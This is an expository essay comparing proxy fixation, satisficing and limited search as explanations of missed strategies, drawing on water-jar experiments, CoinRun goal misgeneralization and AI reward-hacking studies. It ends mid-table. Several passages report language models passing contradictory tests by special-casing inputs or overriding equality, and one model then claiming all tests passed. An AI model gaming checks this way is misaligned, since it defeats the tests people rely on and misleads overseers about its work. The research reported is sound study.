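# Satisficing, limited search and proxy fixation as rival explanations of a missed strategy

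## What a missed strategy is, and three explanations of it

A missed strategy is a better way of doing a task that the solver, whether a person or a computer program, could have used but didn't. There are three main explanations for a miss. The solver may have pursued a slightly different goal from the one it was supposed to pursue, it may have stopped looking because what it had was good enough, or its search may have ended before it reached the better strategy.

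In the standard laboratory example, from 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to work out how to measure a given amount of water with three jars of known size. The jars have no markings, so the solver can only fill them to the brim and pour. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* retells one of the problems, in which the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The volunteers had just practised on several problems that could all be solved with one recipe: fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The recipe works here too, since 49 - 23 - 3 - 3 = 20. It is simpler to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3 units, but many of the volunteers used the recipe.

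If the jars are A, B and C, the recipe is B - A - 2C and the short method is A - C. The two give the same amount exactly when B = 2A + C, which holds for jars of 23, 49 and 3 units because 49 = 46 + 3. After 49 - 23 - 3, the big jar holds 23 units, which the solver could have had at once by filling jar A, the first step of the short method. *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* (Sovansky and Ohlsson, 2016) gives Luchins's full series, which mixes problems where the two methods agree with problems where only one of them works. Three of his problems show the difference.

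| Jars A, B, C | Target | B - A - 2C | A - C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

### When a longer answer counts as a miss

Someone who writes 49 - 23 - 3 - 3 has missed a strategy only if the short method was available, allowed by the rules, within their ability, and better by the stated objective (what they were supposed to achieve).

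Availability is the easiest to check. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 and a target of 100, A - C gives 18 and A + C gives 24, so neither short formula works. Filling the 3-unit jar from the 127-unit jar nine times also leaves 100, but it takes longer than the recipe, so a solver who uses the recipe here has not missed a better strategy.

Whether the short method is *better* depends on the experimenter's instructions, which vary between studies. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness practice and mental rigidity, told participants to apply the simplest and shortest solution. By that standard, the recipe is plainly the worse answer to the 23/49/3 problem. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) told students to solve the problems as quickly as they could while staying accurate, and the instructions they report do not mention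 the number of steps. Under those instructions, a student who gets to 20 by the recipe has given a fully correct answer, and the only question is whether the other method would have been faster.

Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, objected that a practised solver gets through the recipe in a few seconds and would probably need longer to stop, look and discover the short method. He may have underestimated how long the recipe takes, since Crooks and McNeil's students averaged about 26 seconds on the last of ten practice problems and 18 seconds on the last of forty. Still, the objection is a good one, and Shulman designed a task to avoid it. He had students trace pencil mazes while looking at them in a mirror, which made the practised zig-zag path slow and tiring (some needed up to ten minutes for the first maze), whereas the short path took one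 quick upward stroke. He also told them to reach the goal as quickly and smoothly as possible. Of 22 students who began with the mirror, 20 traced the zig-zag path on the first maze that left both paths open, which counts as a miss on any reading of the instructions.

The same condition rules out some claims about AI systems. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes tests of three language models, now well behind the frontier, on mathematics problems. The paper treats the models' need for more than one step to reach higher accuracy as a sign of a mental set, meaning that they were stuck in a habitual approach. That doesn't follow, because if the objective is a correct answer and the extra steps make one more likely, the longer route is the better strategy and the model hasn't missed a strategy by taking it.

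It can also be unclear whether a strategy was permitted because solvers guess at rules nobody has stated. *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies* reports an experiment in which some participants learned beforehand that one elaborate formula would solve all six problems. This was true, but the last three problems also had simpler solutions, which participants were free to use. Those participants solved the problems quickly, failed to use the simpler solutions, and more often said that they had been complying with what the experiment seemed to demand. It seems best to go by the actual rules here. The simpler solutions were permitted, so not using them was a miss, and the participants' mistaken belief about the rules partly explains it.

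The remaining question is whether students were able to use the short method. A problem that only the short method solves, like the one with jars of 28, 76 and 3, tests this directly. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, none of the students who had done ten practice problems used the short method on both of the next two problems that allowed either method, but all of them then solved the problem that required it, so their misses were not due to inability. Only 43% of students who had done forty practice problems solved that problem, compared with 95% of those who had done none. Because Crooks and McNeil assigned students to the groups at random, most of the forty-problem group could presumably have done the arithmetic too, before so much practice (or plain tiredness) interfered.

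### Three stories about one solver

Suppose now that the experimenter asks for 20 units in the fewest pours and allows one minute. The stated objective is clear. The minute is the search budget, which is the time, steps or attempts a solver may spend before answering. For a language model, the budget is often a number of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The solver, who has done five practice problems, writes 49 - 23 - 3 - 3.

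In one explanation, she is trying to apply the taught formula correctly. This is a proxy objective, a goal that usually agrees with the stated one but can conflict with it. On the practice problems the two agreed, because applying the formula correctly also reached the target. On the sixth problem they conflict, and she follows the formula. Choosing by the proxy even where it conflicts with the stated objective is proxy fixation. Unlike in the other explanations, she would write down the formula even if she noticed that 23 - 3 is also 20, because she thinks the short answer doesn't serve the purpose of the exercise.

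In another story she wants the fewest pours, as asked, but she also wants to be done. She gets 20, checks the subtraction and puts down her pencil with forty seconds left. If someone asked her whether a shorter way existed, she might say "probably". This is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping. Her standard, called an aspiration level, is "any sequence of pours that leaves 20 units". If it had been "two pours at most", the recipe would not have met it and she would have kept looking. An aspiration level can be too low, but it can also be sensible, because searching takes time and effort and may turn up nothing. The optimal level, given that time and effort and the chance of finding something better, is called the reservation value.

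In the last story she keeps looking. With the recipe's answer as a fallback, she tries other combinations, starting with the 49-unit jar because it is the biggest, but the minute ends before she gets to the 23-unit jar. This is limited search, because she would have found the strategy she missed if she had had another thirty seconds.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same miss. If the minute is nearly over, a solver may reasonably lower her standard and accept the first correct answer, and then both the budget and the aspiration level explain the miss. Participants in *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies* gave a mixture of reasons. They said they had kept to the elaborate formula to comply with what they took to be the experiment's demands, for speed and convenience, and because they expected fewer of the problems to allow an alternative. Compliance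 sounds like a proxy objective. Speed and convenience sound like satisficing, and so does the low expectation, since someone who doubts that a shorter solution exists has little reason to search for one. Such reports are weak evidence about causes, because people can be wrong about why they did something, but they do suggest that a miss may not have a single explanation. Binz and Schulz (2021) go further in combining the explanations, accounting for Luchins's findings with a model of a solver that seeks reward under limits on its time.

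### Method fixation and inability

A fourth possibility, method fixation, is easily confused with proxy fixation. The solver wants the fewest pours and is using her remaining time to look for a shorter answer, but her attention keeps returning to the big jar and the familiar sequence. A proxy-fixated solver would not be looking for an alternative at all. Psychologists call method fixation the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set or attitude. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit disorder that reviews the jar research, describes recordings of solvers thinking aloud who were searching for an alternative but kept starting with the wrong element.

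Method fixation persists partly because the practised method still works. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, point out that as long as it reaches the target, the solver gets no feedback that it needs changing, so she has to abandon it of her own accord.

Sovansky and Ohlsson reproduced the effect with a small, simple computer model. Their program usually starts by replaying the last solution that worked, if it has one in memory. If that fails, it picks whichever jar brings the amount closest to the target, step by step, and as a last resort it picks jars partly at random. One version of the program can store five steps and the other only three. The recipe has four (add B, subtract A, subtract C, subtract C), so the three-step version cannot store it. That version worked from the jars in each problem and always found the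 short method, while the five-step version replayed the recipe on 90% of the first two problems that allowed both. Both versions have the same goal of reaching the target, so the model contains no proxy objective. But the program stops at the first answer that works, so it could equally be described as a satisficer that usually tries its last successful method first. It is also unclear how closely people resemble the model, because, as Winter and Ohlsson note in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task*, there is still no clear consensus on which strategies people use on the jars.

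Shulman's mirror mazes show how hard it can be to tell a fixed method from a changed goal. In Shulman's account, the students became so absorbed in guiding their hands along the zig-zag path that the path and its difficulty came to matter more to them than the goal, which suggests proxy fixation. Yet every student who had kept to the long path was amazed afterwards to have missed the short one, and said that they had not seen it was open. People who have come to care about the wrong thing have no particular reason to be amazed, so method fixation fits the students' remarks better, although Shulman's description is consistent with some of both.

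Inability is separate. A solver is unable when she could not find or carry out the strategy under any reasonable budget or instruction, as with a small child who cannot yet subtract. Failing once, under one set of conditions, doesn't establish inability. The forty-problem group shows why, as does the opposite case of a solver who fails when given one minute but succeeds when given five.

### Why the cause matters

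Each cause has its own remedy, and the wrong remedy can be useless. More time helps a solver who ran out of it, but not one who stopped with time to spare. That solver needs a higher standard, or some reason to think that looking further will be worthwhile. A solver who is aiming at the formula needs a clearer statement of the objective or a change in what earns her credit, because an extra minute will only let her check the formula again. For method fixation, a single failure can help a lot. After the one problem on which the recipe didn't work, the share of Crooks and McNeil's ten-problem group who used the short method on both of the next two problems rose from none to 60%. If the solver lacks the ability, the remedy is teaching or a different solver.

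The causes also differ in what happens as solvers become more capable. A faster searcher examines more strategies in the same time, so limited search should matter less. A more capable satisficer reaches her standard sooner and, if the standard is unchanged, does no worse than before. Only proxy fixation implies that a more capable solver may do worse on the stated objective, because she applies her added ability to the proxy. Where the proxy and the objective favor different strategies, she may find ones that serve the proxy extremely well and the objective badly, including some that a weaker solver would never have thought of.

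Method fixation may also get worse with ability. Among Sovansky and Ohlsson's 67 students, those with greater working memory capacity (how much a person can hold in mind during a task) tended to use the short method less often. The correlation was modest, at -0.28, and the difference between the high-capacity and low-capacity groups was not statistically significant, though it was in the same direction as in their model. But the harm is of a different kind. The high-capacity students solved about as many problems as the others and only used a couple of extra pours. They were still trying to get 20 units of water into a jar, so a problem on which the recipe failed gave them a reason to drop it. A solver whose aim is to apply the recipe may only take the same failure as a reason to apply it more carefully.

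## First explanation: the agent pursues a proxy objective

A water-jar solver who writes 49 - 23 - 3 - 3 because she thinks the exercise is about the formula has missed the short method. But she applied the formula correctly, so she achieved the goal she actually had. A solver who lacked the skill or ran out of time would often leave some sign of it, such as an arithmetic slip or an unfinished line. The proxy explanation is therefore most convincing when the work is competent throughout but directed at the wrong goal.

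The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways a capable AI system can come to have the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, a developer or user gives the system a goal that is only a proxy for what they intended. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, which can happen even if the developer specified the goal perfectly.

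### How training leaves the objective open

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives points, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more. Suppose a developer uses this method to train an agent to fetch a coin. She gives it 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin happens to be at the far right.

Let R be the points the agent earns under this rule, and R′ the points it would have earned if the developer had rewarded reaching the right-hand end instead. In the training levels, R = R′ whatever the agent does, because it gets the coin if and only if it reaches the end. The algorithm uses only the points, so it would make the same adjustments under either rule. An agent that heads for coins and an agent that heads right therefore get the same score, and more training on such levels can't distinguish between them. Which behavior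 the agent learns depends on which is easier for that kind of learner to acquire.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent will often learn a proxy instead of the real objective. The proxy may depend on simpler features, and it may provide more frequent feedback along the way. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

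The two agents behave differently only when the coin moves. If the developer puts it on a ledge halfway along the level, the coin-seeker still earns 10 points, but the agent that heads right earns nothing unless it happens to hit the coin. She could not have predicted this failure from the agent's training record.

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns a low reward in the new environment but its behaviour still looks goal-directed. To test whether it looks goal-directed, they compare two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that something pursuing a goal would take that path, averaged over the goals it might have. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that a "device" would take it, where a device is a rule that turns observations into actions without pursuing a goal. If p_agt(τ) is larger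 on average, the agent has kept its abilities and is using them for the wrong goal. Otherwise, its behaviour doesn't count as goal-directed.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had built to be clear cases. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path of mostly random wandering. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so in their video-game experiments they had to judge more informally what the agent seemed to be pursuing.

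### CoinRun

The best known of those experiments uses CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end. For the test, they moved the coin to a random reachable place.

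The trained agent still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent can hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would collect the coin if it were invisible. The real agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when they had only ever seen it at the end of the level, so the coin did influence them slightly.

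Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably, and further randomization improved them again. One commenter on an earlier write-up, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, read the chart as showing that the 2% had cut the failures to about a third. We would expect this from the argument about R and R′, since even a few levels on which the two disagree give the algorithm some basis for distinguishing them.

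But the 2% figure does not apply to every game. In another game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and at first the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. The researchers then varied the training by placing the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still took it close to the cheese most of the time.

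Each agent in these experiments has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how many points the agent is likely to earn from its current position. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the actor doesn't use them during play, so its moves may not lead to the positions with the highest estimates. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

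They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same proxy should have stopped there or gone back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the developer had rewarded neither.

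A third game shows a different kind of proxy, in which the agent overvalues something useful only as a means. The agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key in sight was a good policy. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

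### What the explanation predicts

If an agent misses a strategy because it is pursuing a proxy, it should pursue the proxy competently, as the CoinRun agent did when it dodged enemies on its way to the wrong place. It should also reject the better strategy even when it sees it, like the solver who notices that 23 - 3 is also 20 and writes out the formula anyway. A satisficer might well take a better option if someone pointed it out and it took no effort, and a solver whose search was too short certainly would.

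The explanation also predicts that a larger budget won't fix the problem, since the agent will use it to pursue the proxy. CoinRun provides a crude version of this test. The agent could walk through a wall, which gave it room to continue, and it went further right.

### Language models that pass the wrong tests

CoinRun agents are small networks trained on one game. For today's language models, much of the evidence about proxies comes from programming. Programmers check code with tests, short pieces of code that run a program and compare its output with the expected output. A program that passes its tests usually also meets its specification (the written description of the task), so researchers have to make the two goals conflict to find out which one a model is pursuing.

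In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing sets of programming problems. They either changed one expected output to a wrong value or added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that no honest program could pass both. Their instructions told the models to stop if they found a flawed test, explain what was wrong with it, and not bend the code to pass it. The better strategy was therefore available and stated in the instructions, and a model could pass the tests only by violating the specification.

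GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. SWE-bench is a collection of bugs in real software projects. On short algorithm puzzles with one wrong value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

Some of the cheating took considerable skill. One test required the same error code to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any text. On the SWE-bench problems, more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than an older one.

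*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. In a later extension, Kimi K3 cheated in 69% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120.

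The agent could see the better strategy in nearly all of these cases. Two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the attempts (GPT-5.6 Sol also rated its own, without seeing whose they were). They agreed that the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 attempts that involved cheating. On a binary search task, for example, Gemini wrote a correct algorithm but added a line for the input in the faulty test, which returned the wrong answer that the test required. Gemini then reported that all tests passed.

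But these models may not have been violating their stated objective. Ozer and Nti had told them to follow the specification, and had also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A model that treated acceptance as the real goal was arguably following one of its two instructions. When the researchers kept the sentence about acceptance but added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, there was no cheating in 280 attempts across the seven models. A model whose behaviour changes this easily probably doesn't have a fixed wrong goal like those CoinRun agents acquire in training. It seems more likely that five of the seven models tend to favour the tests when their instructions leave a conflict unresolved.

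ImpossibleBench is better evidence of proxy fixation, because GPT-5 cheated even though the instructions settled the conflict. The wording still made a large difference on the short puzzles with contradictory tests, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions Zhong and colleagues tried and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench problems, stricter wording only reduced the cheating rate from 66% to 54%. Ozer and Nti's tasks were all small, so their result doesn't show whether newer models would also obey a clear priority in a large software project.

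Letting the models stop reduced cheating more than stricter wording did. In the main experiment, the models had to continue for a fixed number of turns and were told about each failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let them flag a task for a human and end the session, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 evidently had some tendency toward the honest strategy, since it usually took it once the researchers made it an explicit way to finish.

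The evidence on budgets fits the proxy explanation but isn't very strong. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38% on the contradictory SWE-bench problems, but it also raised the pass rate on the original problems from 80% to 83%, so the extra attempts helped with honest work too. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in longer programming tasks. It measures the reward hacking gap, which is large when a program scores well on its validation tests but does worse in realistic use. More search did not reliably close the gap and in several settings widened it, especially among the worst cases.

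A larger budget should help an agent whose only problem is too little search, but it can fail to help for reasons unrelated to proxies. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), which tests AI agents on legal work, more reasoning effort raised average accuracy, but unevenly. On a few matters, accuracy at the highest setting was less than half its level at medium effort, and the paper attributes this to the additional reasoning entrenching a wrong approach. An agent that pursues the right legal answer but has settled on a bad method can therefore benefit as little from a larger budget as one that pursues a proxy.

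### MedEinst and the captured first guess

Method fixation can look very much like proxy pursuit to an observer. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for method fixation with 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The first description in each pair is a control case, whose correct diagnosis is, say, disease A. To make the second, the trap case, a language model replaced the details that pointed to A with details that pointed to a close competitor, B, and left the rest unchanged. A doctor reading the trap case carefully should diagnose B.

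The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the control case correctly:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs diagnosed as A both times) / (pairs in which the control case was correctly diagnosed as A)

The results below, all in percent, are for models from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Control correct | Both correct | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
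| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 11.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5 | 11.4 | 43.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 |
| Lingshu-32B | 27.7 | 6.2 | 54.2 |

GPT-5 got about 54 control cases right out of every 100 pairs. In the trap cases paired with those 54, it repeated the old diagnosis about 28 times, switched to the correct one about 16 times, and gave another answer about 10 times.

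Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to the trap. They also claim that scaling makes the problem worse, because larger models form stronger expectations that are harder to override. Their table supports the first claim better than the second. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate fell between 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, then stayed flat as size rose sevenfold. In the Lingshu family of medical models, it rose with size. The table gives no sizes for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their high rates aren't evidence about the effect of size.

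Some of these errors may be due to inability. The researchers deliberately chose control cases in which A and B were almost equally probable. A model that can't tell the two apart and always guesses A will get the control case right by luck and the trap case wrong, which counts as fixation under the Bias Trap Rate. But inability can't explain all of the errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also served as judges of the trap cases, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of them agreed that the new evidence pointed to B. Strong models could often see what the evidence meant when someone directed them to it.

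This looks more like a captured first guess than a wrong objective. The task offered no reward for repeating A, and the answers in both cases can be explained without a proxy such as "give the typical diagnosis for this kind of story" if a model aims for the correct diagnosis but forms an impression early and doesn't revise it. GPT-5's errors also fit a captured first guess. It overlooked the decisive symptom in more than 35% of them, mentioned it but analysed it too little in 43%, and argued its way back to its first idea in 22%. The 43% might equally be limited search or satisficing, so MedEinst probably contains a mixture. Ozer and Nti's cheating agents, by contrast, recognised the decisive fact 97% of the time and acted against it.

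The remedy also suggests that the model was aiming at the right diagnosis. Chen and colleagues built a system around Qwen3-32B that makes the model list the patient's symptoms separately from its first guesses and then look for evidence that distinguishes the candidate diseases. This reduced the Bias Trap Rate from 43.5% to 38.3% without changing what the model was supposed to achieve. Adding experience from solved training cases lowered the rate to 33.8%. These gains are modest, but there would be little reason to expect any if the model had been aiming at something else.

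An experiment with board games separates the goal from the familiar reading more cleanly. Alam (2026, *Beyond Perception Errors*) showed 14 models that can read images finished boards from four games and asked who had won or lost. Under the usual rules, the models were right 67.1% of the time. Under reversed rules, such as three in a row losing at tic-tac-toe, they were right 52.5% of the time on the same boards, barely better than guessing between the two players.

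Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless labels KAP and POM, and accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%. When he explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy fell back to 53.5%. The questions were about the same boards throughout, and a new label is unlikely to have given the models a different objective. The idea of winning seems to have made them more likely to apply the familiar rule, much as a familiar solution holds a player's attention in the chess experiments on method fixation.

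### Is the proxy just a sensible shortcut?

The main objection to the proxy explanation is that following a proxy can be a good way of pursuing the real objective. Langosco and colleagues themselves cite a 2010 paper by Singh and others that found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. In a maze with twice as many chests as keys, "pick up every key" is an excellent rule, and it takes far less planning than working out which key to fetch for which chest. An agent that follows the rule may have the right goal but too little capacity to do better, which would put the miss closer to limited search.

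The usual reply is that an agent should drop a shortcut once the shortcut visibly fails and checking takes little effort. If the agent keeps using it after that, the reason can't be that the shortcut serves the objective.

This reply is weaker than it looks in the case of CoinRun. The coin is visible on the screen, but the agent's network has no memory of earlier frames and stopped learning when training ended. Nothing in the network registers a loss when the agent runs past the coin, so the agent would keep going whether moving right was its goal or just a habit that used to collect coins. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain the behaviour and claim only that a plausible proxy exists. CoinRun shows that training can produce competent behaviour that serves the wrong end, but not that the agent prefers that end, as the solver who writes out the formula on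 purpose does.

The programming agents are a fairer test, because they could read the specification, run the tests and compare the two. Nearly all of the cheating agents noticed that the two conflicted, and reporting this honestly would have taken a sentence or two. Gemini's binary search solution already contained the correct algorithm, so the cheat added a line and saved no work. Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on problems that were easier in their original form. One would expect the reverse if cheating were a way of coping with limited capacity, although the researchers point out that cheating on a hard problem also requires understanding the code.

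Some evidence points the other way. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's original experiment, a message about repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, roughly as one would expect if cheating were partly a fallback for an agent that expects to fail. But the comparison was exploratory, and a threat of shutdown had no such effect. Overall, limited capacity seems a poor excuse for agents that had seen the conflict and could easily report it. Unclear instructions are a better excuse, but they don't excuse GPT-5's results on ImpossibleBench, where its instructions were to stop.

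## Second explanation: the agent stopped at a good-enough solution

The solver who stops with forty seconds left has a good-enough answer. Whether stopping is a mistake depends on how much time and effort another look would have taken and what she could expect to gain from it.

### Simon's case for stopping early

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to the assumption in the economics of his time that a person knows what each available action might lead to, can put a value on every outcome, and picks the action that comes out best. He saw no evidence that anyone does, or could do, these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

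In the simplest version of Simon's alternative, the chooser sorts outcomes into only two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the boundary between them is her aspiration level. She examines actions one at a time and takes the first that leads to a satisfactory outcome. Simon named this procedure satisficing in a paper the following year.

Stopping at a good-enough solution can save a lot of work in chess. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 ways. A player who wants only a move that leads to a clearly won position can pick a promising one, check the opponent's replies, and drop it if one of them spoils the plan. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. He added that a player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying about whether another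 move also forces mate. The player loses nothing by this, because all wins count the same under the rules of chess. But if someone had asked for the quickest mate, the same habit could easily cause the player to miss it.

Simon's other example is a person selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. This treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though $25,000 is plainly better. Simon defended this by pointing out that offers often arrive one after another, so the seller has to accept or refuse the $16,000 before she knows whether anyone will offer $25,000.

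Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, which keeps the levels close to what the environment can supply. A solver who finds nothing satisfactory can instead keep her standard and consider more options, and Simon thought more persistent creatures would do this more. If he was right about falling standards, a run of hard problems could lead a solver to accept too poor a solution to an easier one.

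### The level that costs would justify

A solver who follows Simon's rule knows when to stop, but her level may not be a good one. The theory of optimal stopping derives the level from what further search requires and may yield. Simon did this for the house seller in an appendix. The seller's best acceptance price on any day is the amount she can expect to get later if she doesn't sell that day, so she can calculate it backwards from the last day.

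Suppose the highest offer each day is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and she must sell within three days. On the third day she takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day she should therefore accept only offers above $15,000. Half the time she gets one, for an average of $17,500, and half the time she waits and gets $15,000 on average, so if she waits past the first day she can expect $16,250. On the first day she should therefore accept only offers above $16,250.

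The calculation is easy only because the example specifies how likely each offer is. As Simon pointed out, a real seller would need almost complete information about the offers she might get on every remaining day to do it. Without that information, she will probably set a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust. An optimal stopper and a satisficer both stop at a threshold, so their behavior can look the same. But the optimal stopper's threshold follows from the costs and the odds, while the satisficer's may come from habit or experience.

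Problem-solving usually differs from selling a house in two ways. A solver can return to an earlier answer, and each further look uses resources such as effort, time or (for a language model) tokens. Let c be the value of the resources one more look uses, X the value it may reveal, and y the value of her best answer so far. She gains X - y if X is higher than y and nothing otherwise, so her expected gain is E[max(X - y, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything X might be. Another look is worth it if this average is greater than c.

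The better her current answer, the less she can expect to gain. So there is one value, z, at which the expected gain exactly equals the cost:

c = E[max(X - z, 0)]

This z is the reservation value. If her best answer is worth less than z, one more look is worthwhile. If it is worth more, one more look isn't worthwhile, and neither is a plan to take several, because her best answer can only improve, which would make each later look worth even less.

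Now suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that a look beats z is 1 - z, and the average gain when it does is (1 - z)/2. Multiplying them gives c = (1 - z)²/2, and therefore

z = 1 - √(2c)

If each look reduces the payoff by 0.02, then z = 0.8. A look has a one-in-five chance of reaching that level, so the search takes five looks on average. If each look reduces the payoff by only 0.005, the level rises to 0.9 and the search takes ten looks on average.

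| Cost of a look | Reservation value | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Average value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Suppose a solver loses 0.02 points for each answer she examines and has found one worth 0.85. The next answer has a 15% chance of being better, and if it is, the average improvement is 0.075. Her expected gain from examining it is therefore about 0.011, less than the 0.02 she would lose, so she should stop. Now suppose there were 20 possible answers and this was the third she examined. The chance that at least one of the other 17 is better is about 94%. If the stated objective counts only the quality of the answer, as it usually does, she has almost certainly missed a better option, even though stopping was not an error. Examining all 20 would have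 given her an answer worth about 0.95 on average, but she would have lost 0.40 points in total.

If each look reduced her payoff by 0.005, stopping at 0.85 would have been a mistake, because the expected gain from another look was 0.011. Someone who knows only that she stopped at 0.85 can't tell whether she was right to stop.

### An experiment that recorded the search

A final choice alone isn't enough to test for satisficing, so Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), recorded how people's choices changed while they were still deciding. The options were amounts of money written as sums in words. For example, "nine minus four plus six minus two" was worth $9. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven additions and subtractions in each. The average option was worth about $4, and a few were worth far more, up to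 a limit of $35. The researchers therefore knew which option was best, and it is safe to assume that the students wanted more money.

In the first experiment, 22 students chose among sums and could take as long as they liked. They failed to choose the best option in almost 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. The failure rate rose from 7% with ten simple sums to 65% with forty complicated ones, where the average loss was $7.12.

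In the main experiment, 76 students had up to two minutes a round and could change their selection whenever they wanted. A computer picked a moment at random, with early moments more likely than late ones, and only the option selected at that moment counted for payment. A student who had just worked out that an option was worth $9 had good reason to select it immediately, in case the moment came while she was still looking. Her successive selections are therefore a record of the best option she had found so far.

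If she is satisficing, each new selection in the record should be worth more than the last, because someone who works through options one at a time will switch only when she finds something better. She should also keep searching while her selection is worth less than some fixed level, and stop once it is worth more.

For almost 70% of the students, more than 90% of their selections fitted the first condition. Random clicking would also produce some switches to better options, so Caplin and colleagues compared each student with 1,000 simulated students who chose at random. Of the 76 students, 68 (89%) did better than at least 95% of their simulated counterparts, and they used these 68 students to test the second condition.

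For that test, they assumed that all students facing the same kind of list had the same level z, apart from random variation. The probability that a student stops with an option worth v is then Φ(v - z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A student is therefore 50% likely to stop when the option is worth z, and 84% likely when it is worth a dollar more. The researchers then chose the z that best fitted the students' decisions.

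| Options in the list | Level with simple sums | Level with complicated sums |
|---|---|---|
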